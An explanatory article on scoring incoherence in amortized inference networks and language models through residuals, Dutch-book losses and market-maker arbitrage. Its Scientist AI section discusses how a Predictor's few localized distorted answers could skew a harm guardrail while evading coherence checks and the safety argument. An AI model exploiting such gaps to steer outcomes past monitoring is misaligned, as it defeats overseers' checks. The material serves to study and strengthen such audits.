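# Measuring incoherence in amortized inference networks and setting tolerance thresholds

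## What it means for an inference network's answers to be incoherent

Bayesian inference calculates how probable something is given the evidence. It combines a prior, the probabilities before the evidence arrives, with a model of how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. The result is called the posterior. For most interesting problems, the exact calculation takes too much computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) gives the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet given that it is raining may be easy to compute. The probability of rain given wet grass is harder, because it requires a sum over every other cause of wet grass and every unstated circumstance, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. Thirty unstated yes-or-no circumstances already make about a billion combinations.

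An amortized inference network is a neural network that does most of this computation in advance. After training on many problems, it outputs posterior probabilities, densities or samples directly, without running inference from scratch for each problem. The word "amortized" comes from accounting and refers to spreading the one-time computation of training over all the later analyses. However, the network computes each answer separately, and usually nothing in the computation forces its answers to different questions to be consistent with one another. A group of answers is incoherent when no single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

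### How the network learns

An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, shows what amortization saves. As *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes it, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and keeps the values whose simulated data fall within a set distance of the real observation. Sequential versions focus on one observation in stages, so the analyst must start again for each new observation. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortized algorithm as one that, after a single run, permits inference for any observation without heavy computation.

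To train the network, its builders write a simulator that draws an unknown quantity z from the prior and then draws data y given that z. The network receives y and outputs a distribution q(z | y), which the loss compares with the simulator's z. A common loss is the log score, −log q(z | y), which is small when the network gave the true z a high probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) states that for this to work, the loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when, and only when, the network outputs the true distribution.

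A yes-or-no question shows why. If the exact posterior probability is p and the network outputs q, the expected log loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its derivative is zero only at q = p. With p = 0.30, an output of 0.30 costs 0.611 on average and an output of 0.36 costs 0.619. The training process never has access to p. It has only simulated outcomes, yet pushing the average loss down pushes q toward a posterior that nobody has calculated. The network reaches that posterior only in the limit of unlimited simulations, and only if it is flexible enough to represent it.

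After training, one forward pass (a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns the input into an output) replaces the sum over possibilities. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, reports that drawing posterior samples this way takes milliseconds in many cases. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes one network trained to map any plausible pair of datasets to an approximate posterior, but warns that the approximation is valid only for the range of cases that the simulator covered.

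### Probabilities, densities and samples

An auditor can measure different things depending on what the network returns. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library whose networks can produce point estimates, likelihoods or full posterior distributions. The library offers a range of networks for sampling and density estimation.

The simplest case is a network that answers a yes-or-no question with a single probability. An auditor can check directly whether these numbers satisfy a law of probability, and a hypothetical bettor can wager at the odds they imply.

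Some networks return a density over a continuous quantity. The data-borrowing network, for example, outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The auditor can integrate the density to get the probability of any range, or compare two densities point by point. A Gaussian always has total probability one, so a single answer cannot contradict itself, and violations appear only between answers to different inputs.

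Other networks return only samples, so the auditor must estimate probabilities by counting. If an event occurs in 360 of 1,000 draws, its estimated probability is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.015, and this sampling error affects every score computed from the estimate. Scores that compare two sets of samples still work, but scores that need the density at a point require further approximation.

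The above does not apply to networks that learn the likelihood, or a ratio of likelihoods, and leave the posterior to a later sampling algorithm. *Simulation-Based Inference* notes that a badly tuned sampler can give wrong results however good the network is, so an incoherent result from such a system may come from the sampler.

### Query sets and residuals

Three laws do most of the work in a coherence audit. For any events A and B:

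- Complement: P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- Product: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).
- Total probability: P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A).

The last law extends to any number of mutually exclusive cases that together cover all the possibilities. The probability of B is then the sum of its probabilities in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case.

A query set is a group of questions whose answers are related by one of these laws. Let A be "it rained overnight" and B be "the grass is wet at noon". Suppose a network, queried in separate calls, returns 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B given A, and 0.36 for "A and B". Each number is reasonable alone, but by the product law the first two imply that the third should be 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. The network's direct answer, 0.36, is the queried probability, and the value computed from its other answers, 0.30, is the implied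 probability. The residual is the queried probability minus the implied one, here 0.06.

The coherent set for these questions contains every triple of answers that some single distribution could produce. It includes (0.50, 0.60, 0.30), which comes from any distribution that gives probability 0.30 to rain with wet grass, 0.20 to rain with dry grass, and the remaining 0.50 to the two cases without rain, split in any way. No distribution produces (0.50, 0.60, 0.36), because rain with wet grass would need probability 0.30 and 0.36 at once. The coherent set consists of the triples (a, b, c) with c = a × b, which form a curved surface inside a cube.

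Because of this curvature, an auditor who averages answers across networks or wordings before applying the product law can create a violation that none of the original answers had. For example, suppose two networks answer (0.80, 0.20, 0.16) and (0.20, 0.80, 0.16). Both triples are coherent, but their average is (0.50, 0.50, 0.16). The first two entries of the average imply a joint probability of 0.25, so the residual is −0.09. Averages of coherent answers stay coherent when the query set has no conditional questions.

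A residual also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Lowering the joint probability to 0.30 would repair the example, but so would raising the probability of B given A to 0.72 or the probability of A to 0.60. The repaired answers might still be inaccurate, because coherence requires only that the network's answers agree with each other, not with the exact posterior. A bias that shifts all the answers in a query set in a mutually consistent way leaves no residual.

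The law of total probability gives larger query sets. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asks a model directly for the probability of a claim, then for the probability of each state of some hidden factor, such as whether a news source is careful, and for the probability of the claim given each state. A factor with K states requires 1 + 2K questions, and Potash puts each in a separate call so that the model can't see its other answers. Some current language models fail this test persistently. Potash measures the residual in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale the gap between 0.36 and 0.30 is 0.27. A move from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as a move from 33% to 50%, which matters when the questions concern rare harms.

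The same law applies across time. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, compare a model's present prediction with the average of the predictions it would make after each possible next observation, weighted by the model's probabilities for those observations. For a coherent model, the two are equal.

### Why an honest network still has residuals

A network trained only to match the posterior will still break the laws of probability by small amounts, because training stops after finitely many simulations and a finite network cannot represent every posterior exactly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe two ways in which training on a space of theories falls short. It can miss a whole region of good explanations, or it can find the region but get its shape slightly wrong, which leaves small inconsistencies in how the pieces of a theory fit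 together. They call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation reduces it without any new data. These errors can vary across a query set, and if the network is 0.02 too high on one question and 0.03 too low on a related one, its answers become incoherent.

Noise adds to this when the network samples or when rewording the question changes the answer. Rounding the three answers to two decimals can also produce a residual by itself, but only about 0.01 in the running example, far short of 0.06.

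An audit should therefore measure how large a network's residuals are compared with what noise and imperfect training would produce, not whether they are exactly zero. Reason and colleagues note that networks trained to map a dataset straight to a prediction fall short of exact coherence in practice, and that a procedure's Bayesian origins do not determine how severe its incoherence will be. Requiring zero residuals would fail every such network.

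It also matters where the residuals occur. Reason and colleagues define coherence locally, for a particular data history, target and update, and a model that is coherent for one combination may not be for another. A low average residual is therefore only weak evidence that a model is coherent for every combination. If the joint answer shifts by 0.06 in 10 of 1,000 query sets, the average absolute residual changes by at most 0.0006.

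### The Scientist AI Predictor

Incoherence bears on safety most directly in Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that estimates how probable statements are and does not pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. Its central component, the Predictor Q, takes a context x and a statement y, both in natural language, mathematics or code, and returns Q(y | x), a number between 0 and 1 with a fixed number of binary digits. Q keeps no memory between queries.

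The target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. That dataset records most text as the fact that somebody made a claim, and leaves the truth of the claim as something to infer. The paper does not supply a finished training algorithm. It lists requirements, and the main one is an objective J that is zero when Q equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. For the safety argument, J must also be a weighted average of losses on single queries,

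J(Q) = E[J<sub>(x,y)</sub>(Q)],

where the average runs over a distribution of training queries that gives a minimum weight to questions about harm. No part of training may reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

The 2026 paper says the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution" and calls a neural network's fast, direct answers "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution". The 2025 paper describes such answers as "not always very coherent" and prone to biases. Both papers propose slower reasoning as the remedy. In the 2026 design, a second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements relevant to the question, the Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over them. If the Predictor were coherent, this average would equal its direct answer by the law of total probability, so the two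 answers form a query set.

A guardrail then uses the Predictor's probabilities to decide what to release. It withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold α, compared with staying silent. For example, if the predicted probability of harm is 0.0100 with silence and 0.0130 with release, the log-odds rise by 0.265, and a guardrail with α = 0.25 withholds the output. If the second probability were 0.0125, the rise would be 0.226 and the guardrail would release it. This shift of 0.0005 reverses the decision but would barely affect a residual measured in probability units. The worry is that a few answers of this kind are skewed toward an outcome while all the others stay accurate.

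Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would require many underestimates of risk that support one another, and such patterns are rare among Predictors with the same overall loss. Their example is a mental-health chatbot with 10,000 safety-critical turns. If 1% of Predictors made an error on any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20000</sup>. Their theorem, which does not assume independence, bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor by the largest share of dangerous ones at any loss level before training, multiplied by how far training can concentrate on them.

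According to the paper, steering should make a network's answers incoherent. An explanation that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion should violate the consistency constraints among the stated probabilities, and the objective penalizes such violations. Residuals are therefore worth checking for signs of steering, though ordinary training error also produces them.

The argument is much weaker for small distortions, because it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. The paper grants that localized deviations remain possible at the same overall loss. If a few distorted answers were enough to cause harm, the vanishing fraction in the chatbot example would not apply. Also, no one can directly compute either factor in the bound. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly equal loss. Finding many would refute the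 claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

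## Scoring incoherence as a guaranteed betting loss

A betting loss accounts for every law of probability that relates the queries in a set, whereas a residual tests one law at a time, and the auditor has to pick it. To compute the loss, the auditor treats each of the network's answers as the price of a bet and calculates how much a bettor could be certain of winning at those prices.

### De Finetti's theorem

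Suppose the network gives an event probability p. A bettor may buy or sell, at a price of b × p, a ticket that pays b if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The stake b can be any size. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit whatever happens. If the network gives 0.55 to rain and 0.55 to no rain, a bettor who sells a ticket with stake 1 on each collects 1.10, pays out exactly 1, and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

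Frank Ramsey mentioned Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a finite set of events, no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) presents the theorem as a game in which a bookie posts one price for each event and a gambler then chooses the size and direction of every bet. In an audit, the network's answers are the bookie's prices.

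One direction of the proof is short. If some distribution produced the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every possible world would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

For unconditional questions, the argument for the other direction is geometric. Each possible world corresponds to a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each event that is true in that world. The coherent answers are the weighted averages of these lists, so they form a solid with flat faces and the worlds at its corners. If the network's answers lie outside the solid, a flat plane separates them from it. The direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward the solid, gives the stakes. Every corner lies further along that direction than the network's answers do, so the bets win in every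 world.

### The loss as a linear program

To calculate the size of the best Dutch book, the auditor first lists the events E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub> in the query set and the worlds that they distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, arrange these in a matrix M with one row per event and one column per world. The entry M<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if event i is true in world j, and 0 otherwise. With stakes b<sub>i</sub>, negative for a sale, the bettor's payoff in world j is

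Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub> (M<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>).

The bettor wants the payoff in the worst world to be as high as possible. Writing t for that worst payoff gives a linear program:

maximize t, subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub> (M<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) ≥ t for every world j, and Σ<sub>i</sub> |b<sub>i</sub>| ≤ 1.

Standard software solves such programs exactly. It needs no information about which events actually happened.

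Andrews and Sarkar give an example from stock returns. A model assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but is 0.0334 higher. If these probabilities are used as ticket prices, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the full range wins 0.0111 whatever the return is.

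The running example includes a conditional question, which needs a called-off bet. The bettor buys a ticket on "the grass is wet given that it rained" at 0.60. If it rained, this works like an ordinary ticket on wet grass. If it didn't, both sides get their money back. The network's answers were 0.50 for rain, 0.60 for wet grass given rain, and 0.36 for both. The bettor buys 0.6 of a ticket on rain, buys one called-off ticket, and sells one ticket on "rain and wet grass":

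| World | Rain, bought at 0.50 (stake 0.6) | Wet given rain, bought at 0.60 (stake 1) | Rain and wet, sold at 0.36 (stake 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet grass | +0.30 | +0.40 | −0.64 | +0.06 |
| Rain, dry grass | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.36 | +0.06 |
| No rain | −0.30 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.06 |

The sure profit equals the residual. The rain bet costs 0.30 and pays 0.60 if it rains, which is exactly the price of the called-off ticket. For 0.30, the bettor has therefore built a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and the grass is wet. The implied probability is the cost of building that ticket from the network's other prices, and the queried probability is the price at which the ticket sells.

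Called-off bets also suit networks, which usually answer conditional questions by taking the condition as part of their input. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) shows that a bet placed only after someone learns B is equivalent to one that is void unless B is true. In its example, a person assigns probability 0.4 to "A and B" and 0.8 to B, which implies 0.5 for A given B, but plans to assign A only 0.4 on learning B. A bookie who knows the plan can win 0.08 for certain, whether the bet on A is placed after the person learns B or in advance as a called-off bet.

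### Why the stakes need a cap

Doubling every stake doubles the profit, so without a cap any incoherent network would lose an unlimited amount. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents can do Bayesian inference, avoids the problem by recording only whether a Dutch book exists. That answer is of little use to an auditor whose network will always have some rounding and training error. (If prices move against the bettor with each trade, the profit has a limit without any cap.)

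Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing the sure loss by the money at risk in the bets. If a ticket with stake 1 sells for 0.36, the buyer can lose at most 0.36 and the seller at most 0.64. The paper calls these amounts escrows. Dividing by the bookie's escrow gives a rate of loss, and dividing by the gambler's gives a rate of profit. The two escrows add up to the stake, which is a third possible divisor.

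For several bets, an auditor must also decide whether to add up the amounts or take the largest. De Bona and Staffel list the six resulting measures. For the running example they are:

| Amount that the auditor caps | Sum over the three bets | Loss | Largest single bet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor's escrow | 1.54 | 0.0390 | 0.64 | 0.0938 |
| Network's escrow | 1.06 | 0.0566 | 0.40 | 0.1500 |
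| Stake | 2.60 | 0.0231 | 1.00 | 0.0600 |

Stakes in the ratio 0.6 to 1 to 1 are optimal under all six caps, but the scores for the same three answers range from 0.023 to 0.150. Two published losses can't be compared unless both state the cap. The rest of this section uses the two caps on stakes. The total-stake loss limits the sum of the stakes to 1, and the largest-stake loss limits each stake to 1.

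A cap can also change which answers the bettor uses. Schervish and colleagues (1999) give an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, priced at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. A bettor who sells all three tickets is guaranteed a profit of 0.5 on an escrow of 1.5, a rate of one third. Ignoring the third outcome lowers the guaranteed profit to 0.3, but it also lowers the escrow to 0.7, so the rate rises to three sevenths.

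### The loss as a distance to the coherent set

Both stake caps turn the betting loss into a distance between the network's answers and the coherent set. Let π be a probability distribution over the worlds. It gives event i the probability (Mπ)<sub>i</sub>, so the gap between that distribution's answer and the network's is v<sub>i</sub> = (Mπ)<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>. The proof takes three steps:

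1. For fixed stakes, the payoff in the worst world equals the lowest expected payoff under any π. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, and π may put all its weight on the worst world. The expected payoff under π is Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>.
2. The loss is therefore the maximum over stakes of the minimum over π of Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>. This sum is linear in the stakes and linear in π, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Under those conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places.
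3. Now π is fixed, and the bettor picks the best stakes against known gaps. If the stakes add up to at most 1, the bettor puts everything on the largest gap and wins max<sub>i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub>|. If each stake is at most 1, the bettor stakes the full 1 on every question, in whichever direction wins, for a total of Σ<sub>i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub>|.

Hence

total-stake loss = min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>i</sub> |(Mπ)<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>|,

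largest-stake loss = min<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> |(Mπ)<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>|.

The total-stake loss equals the smallest amount such that moving each answer by at most that amount can make the answers coherent. The largest-stake loss equals the smallest total change that makes them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove the total-stake equivalence, and De Bona and Staffel credit the largest-stake equivalence to De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. De Bona (2017), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, points out that the equivalence gives the distances a meaning in terms of bets and provides an efficient way to calculate the Dutch-book measures.

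An auditor can also check a solver's output by comparing two bounds on the loss. Any set of stakes gives a lower bound, and any distribution gives an upper bound. If the bounds are equal, the stakes and the distribution are both optimal. In the stock example, the stakes guarantee the bettor 0.0111. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the three answers coherent, so no bettor can guarantee more.

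Conditional questions need one change, because they make the coherent set curved. De Bona and Staffel replace the gap for a conditional answer q, for B given A, with a violation, π(A and B) − q × π(A). In the running example every distribution satisfies

0.6 v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> − v<sub>3</sub> = 0.06,

where v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> are the gaps for rain and for "rain and wet grass", and v<sub>2</sub> is the violation. The smallest possible value of the largest gap is then 0.06 / 2.6 = 0.0231, at π(A) = 0.523 and π(A and B) = 0.337. The smallest possible sum is 0.06, which the auditor reaches by lowering the joint answer to 0.30. These match the two losses in the table.

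With conditional questions, the total-stake loss no longer equals the distance the answers must move to become coherent. In the running example, the loss is 0.0231, but all three answers must move by 0.0282 if they move by the same amount until the product law holds. The violation also shrinks as the condition becomes less likely. A conditional answer that is 0.12 too low produces a violation of 0.06 in the example, because it rains half the time. If the probability of rain were 0.01, the same error would produce a violation of 0.0012, because the called-off bet would almost always be void.

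### Which cap measures overall incoherence

Philosophers have argued about which of these measures best captures how incoherent a whole set of opinions is. Julia Staffel prefers the largest-stake loss because a cap on the total stake leads the bettor to put all the money on the single worst conflict, so the loss reflects nothing else. De Bona and Staffel repeat this argument. If the network gives 0.55 to rain and 0.55 to no rain, the total-stake loss is 0.05 and the largest-stake loss is 0.10. Adding an unrelated pair of answers with the same fault leaves the total-stake loss at 0.05 but doubles the largest-stake loss to 0.20. Adding a third pair at 0.65 and 0.65 raises the total-stake loss to 0.15, the same as if the other two pairs were absent. De Bona and Staffel's extreme case is a person who gives probability zero to something certain. Under a total-stake cap, this one answer determines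 the score, however good or bad the rest are.

They prefer stakes to escrows because escrows can give small and large errors about a certain event the same rate of loss. Suppose the network gives probability 0.99 to an event that is certain. The bettor buys a ticket and wins 0.01, which is all that the network's side had at risk, so the rate of loss is 1. The rate would also be 1 if the network gave the event 0.01.

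Preferring the largest-stake loss is reasonable for a philosopher comparing two complete states of opinion, but an auditor chooses how many questions to ask. The largest-stake loss grows as the auditor adds equally faulty questions, so audits of different sizes aren't comparable. Dividing by the number of questions solves this but turns the score into an average, which dilutes the effect if someone has distorted only a few answers. The total-stake loss needs no such correction because it rises only when a new question exposes a worse conflict.

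De Bona and Finger also show that no such measure can meet three requirements an auditor might reasonably have: the score is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, it changes smoothly as the answers change, and it stays the same when someone adds a question that takes no part in any conflict. They propose a weaker form of the last requirement that takes account of how one would repair the answers.

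De Bona and Staffel also use the largest-stake loss to assess how people update from incoherent opinions. They measure the loss before and after adding a new answer and attribute the increase to that answer. For example, Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to not-B, so each faces a loss of 0.10. Jane plans to give A probability 0.5 on learning B, and her loss stays at 0.10. Clara plans to give it 0.3, and her loss rises to 0.23. An auditor could likewise add a suspect conditional answer to a query set that already has a small conflict and record the rise in loss. A rise means that the new answer fits none of the smallest repairs of the other answers, but the error may still lie in those other answers.

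### A complete test of the questions asked

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews argues that de Finetti's theorem has an advantage over hand-picked checks because it holds in both directions. Andrews starts from representation theorems, results of the form "behavior satisfies these axioms if and only if some well-defined objective explains it". Answers that pass tests of complements and products may still break some other law. If their total-stake loss is zero, however, some distribution fits all of them, so those answers break no law of probability. The loss is also continuous in the answers and needs no labels, so Andrews proposes it both for evaluation and as a training penalty.

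Andrews extends the proposal to choices. Afriat's theorem gives the condition under which purchases at varying prices are consistent with maximizing some utility function, and a theorem of Echenique and Saito does the same for beliefs and preferences together. Each theorem has a score that is zero when the choices meet its condition. A network that only answers probability questions makes no choices, so only the de Finetti test applies to it.

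Two of Andrews's suggestions apply here. One is to keep the model's role fixed within a batch, because a model that imitates two different forecasters need not give both the same opinions. The other is to include several wordings of each question, so that disagreement between wordings counts as a violation.

### Losses in current language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the total-stake loss to 15 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 365,100 queries. They drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks on each date, for 100 stock-days. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and predicted the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four ranges allow 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "the return falls in the lowest or the highest range".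 The model answered each question in a separate session, without seeing its other answers, and gave probabilities to four decimal places.

Most experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that had seemed unusually coherent in early exploration. Its mean loss was 0.0021 per unit of total stake. The loss was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding cannot explain losses this large, because rounding to four decimal places changes each answer by at most 0.00005, and by the duality, a change of that size in every answer creates a loss of at most 0.00005.

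Across the 15 models, the mean loss varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation compares whole models on one kind of question, so it does not show that a given model's incoherent answers are also its inaccurate ones.

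Questions that link events produced larger losses. When the model predicted two stocks on the same day, adding the 16 joint events (such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest") raised the mean loss by 0.0024. To check whether this came simply from asking more questions, the researchers compared query sets of equal size, in which the joint events either added up exactly to one of the single-stock events or did not. The sets that added up had losses 0.0010 higher for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison for two days. Two unlinked sets of questions had a combined loss equal to the larger of their separate losses, as the total-stake cap requires.

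The loss also depended on the prompt. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it, while instructions on how to make the forecast and a news headline about the company increased it. Some irrelevant remarks increased it as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from saying that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" or that the user felt optimistic. Repeating each question and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of this incoherence was therefore systematic rather than random.

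Asking about all 14 events in a single query brought GPT-OSS-120B's loss close to zero, about what rounding would produce. The researchers showed this only for that model and set of questions. An auditor should still ask questions separately if people will use the network that way, because a model given the whole list can make the numbers add up, and the audit then measures its arithmetic instead of the consistency of its separate answers. The Scientist AI Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so separate questions match its design.

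The loss also works for events whose outcomes are still unknown. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the mean losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077.

### The cost of checking every law

The linear program has one constraint per world, and the number of worlds can double with each new yes-or-no event. The largest case in the stock experiments has four ranges on each of four days, which makes 256 worlds. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that checking whether a list of probabilities for logical formulas is coherent is the same as probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any distribution fits the list. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the list, and one that did would also make it possible to solve a large class of other hard problems in polynomial time.

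The usual solution is to limit the bettor. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines a series of bettors who may combine at most k questions related by a known rule of inference. With k = 2, a bettor can compare an event with its negation, or two wordings of the same question. With k = 3, the bettor can test a conjunction against its two parts. For any fixed k, the check is feasible because the number of combinations grows polynomially with the number of questions and each linear program is small. The loss never falls as k rises, and it reaches the full Dutch-book loss once k equals the number of questions.

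A bettor limited to small sets of queries can miss conflicts. Suppose the network gives 0.4 to each of three events, of which at most one can happen. Any two of the answers add up to 0.8, which is coherent, so a bettor limited to pairs finds nothing. A bettor who sells all three tickets collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1, so the network's total-stake loss is 0.067. An audit should therefore report the size of the largest query set it used, since a loss of zero rules out conflicts only up to that size.

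Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect conflicts between wordings in models that learn by predicting text. In the example, a training corpus has two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, and writing style partly reveals which of them is writing. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly will give the claim probability (1 + ρ)/2 in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other, where ρ measures how strongly style and author go together. A bettor who sells one ticket in the first style and buys one in the second wins ρ for certain. More data would not remove the gap, because the prediction is correct for the corpus. The two probabilities conflict only if they are read as the model's probability that the claim is true, which should not depend on style.

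### When a low loss is uninformative

A network can have no guaranteed betting loss and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no Dutch book exists against it.

A network can also have a guaranteed betting loss even though it is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as its probabilities indicate. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) considers an event that happens half the time. The network always gives the event the correct answer, 0 or 1, and always gives its negation 0.5. Each answer is calibrated when judged alone, because the negation happens half the time. Yet a bettor who trades on both answers always makes 0.25 per unit of total stake. An audit that reports the average loss as a measure of miscalibration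 is therefore wrong. Kato derives smaller lower bounds on miscalibration that an auditor can prove from the answers alone, and stresses that a bound of zero means "not refuted", never "calibrated".

Dragonevskiy's experiments show how easily a low loss can mislead. They tested SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model with 600 small query sets about negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and similar relations. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop if the median loss was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. The median was 0.024 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.0001 for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

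A later analysis of the same data found that the 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely confident on nearly every question, whether or not it knew the answer. Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (a probability of 0 or 1), and the model scored close to 1. Answers of all zeros and ones are coherent whenever some possible world matches them, so a model that is always certain passes many of the checks automatically. The smallest Qwen model scored between 0.3 and 0.7, where a low loss is more likely to reflect real coherence. SmolLM3-3B was also an exception, since it was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, as an honest model would be.

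The median also obscured large losses on some topics and between question formats. In bets between two formats, the 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.064 per unit of stake. Its median losses were 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, but zero on capital cities. Dragonevskiy had planned the breakdown by topic in advance but compared formats only after seeing the data, so the format result is weaker evidence. Both results give an auditor a reason to report the loss by topic and by question format. The discrepancy between formats also exposed a measurement fault. In one format, an option letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the model's answers.

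Training a model to reduce the loss can produce the same coherent but uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions while penalizing its betting losses on negations and on differences between formats. The median loss on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs collapsed. Some answers settled at 0.5 regardless of the question, and others became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on questions with known answers largely fixed this. The median loss on negations fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 0.848, compared with 0.832 for models trained without the betting penalty.

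## Scoring incoherence with a market maker

The Dutch-book loss needs a cap on stakes because the network's prices stay fixed however much the bettor trades. In an automated market, each purchase raises the price of a ticket and each sale lowers it, so the bettor gains less from each further trade. The largest sure profit is therefore finite without a cap, and it serves as a second measure of incoherence, the market-maker arbitrage score.

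### Why moving prices limit the profit

The usual design comes from the economist Robin Hanson. As *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) describes it, the market maker posts a probability. Any trader may replace it with another by paying the proper score of the old probability and receiving the score of the new one. Under the log score, a trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives

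log(p′/p) if the event happens, and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not,

with natural logarithms. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) multiplies this payoff by a constant b that sets the size of the market, and the calculations below take b = 1.

The rule is equivalent to selling tickets at a rising price. From a starting price of p, a bundle of x tickets costs log(1 − p + p e<sup>x</sup>). At p = 0.50, the first ticket costs 0.620 and raises the price from 0.50 to 0.731. Ten tickets cost 9.307, so they earn a profit of 0.693 if the event happens. Buying more tickets keeps increasing the possible loss, but the profit can never exceed −log p, which is 0.693 here.

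Because the score is proper, a trader who believes the event has probability m expects the most profit from setting the price to m. The expected profit is

KL(m ‖ p) = m log(m/p) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when m = p and positive otherwise.

### The score as a distance

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a forecaster's answers as the opening prices of separate markets, one for each question in a query set. An arbitrageur replaces the answers q<sub>i</sub> with new ones p<sub>i</sub>. The score is the largest profit that the arbitrageur can guarantee in every possible world ω:

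V = max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>ω</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [s(p<sub>i</sub>, ω) − s(q<sub>i</sub>, ω)].

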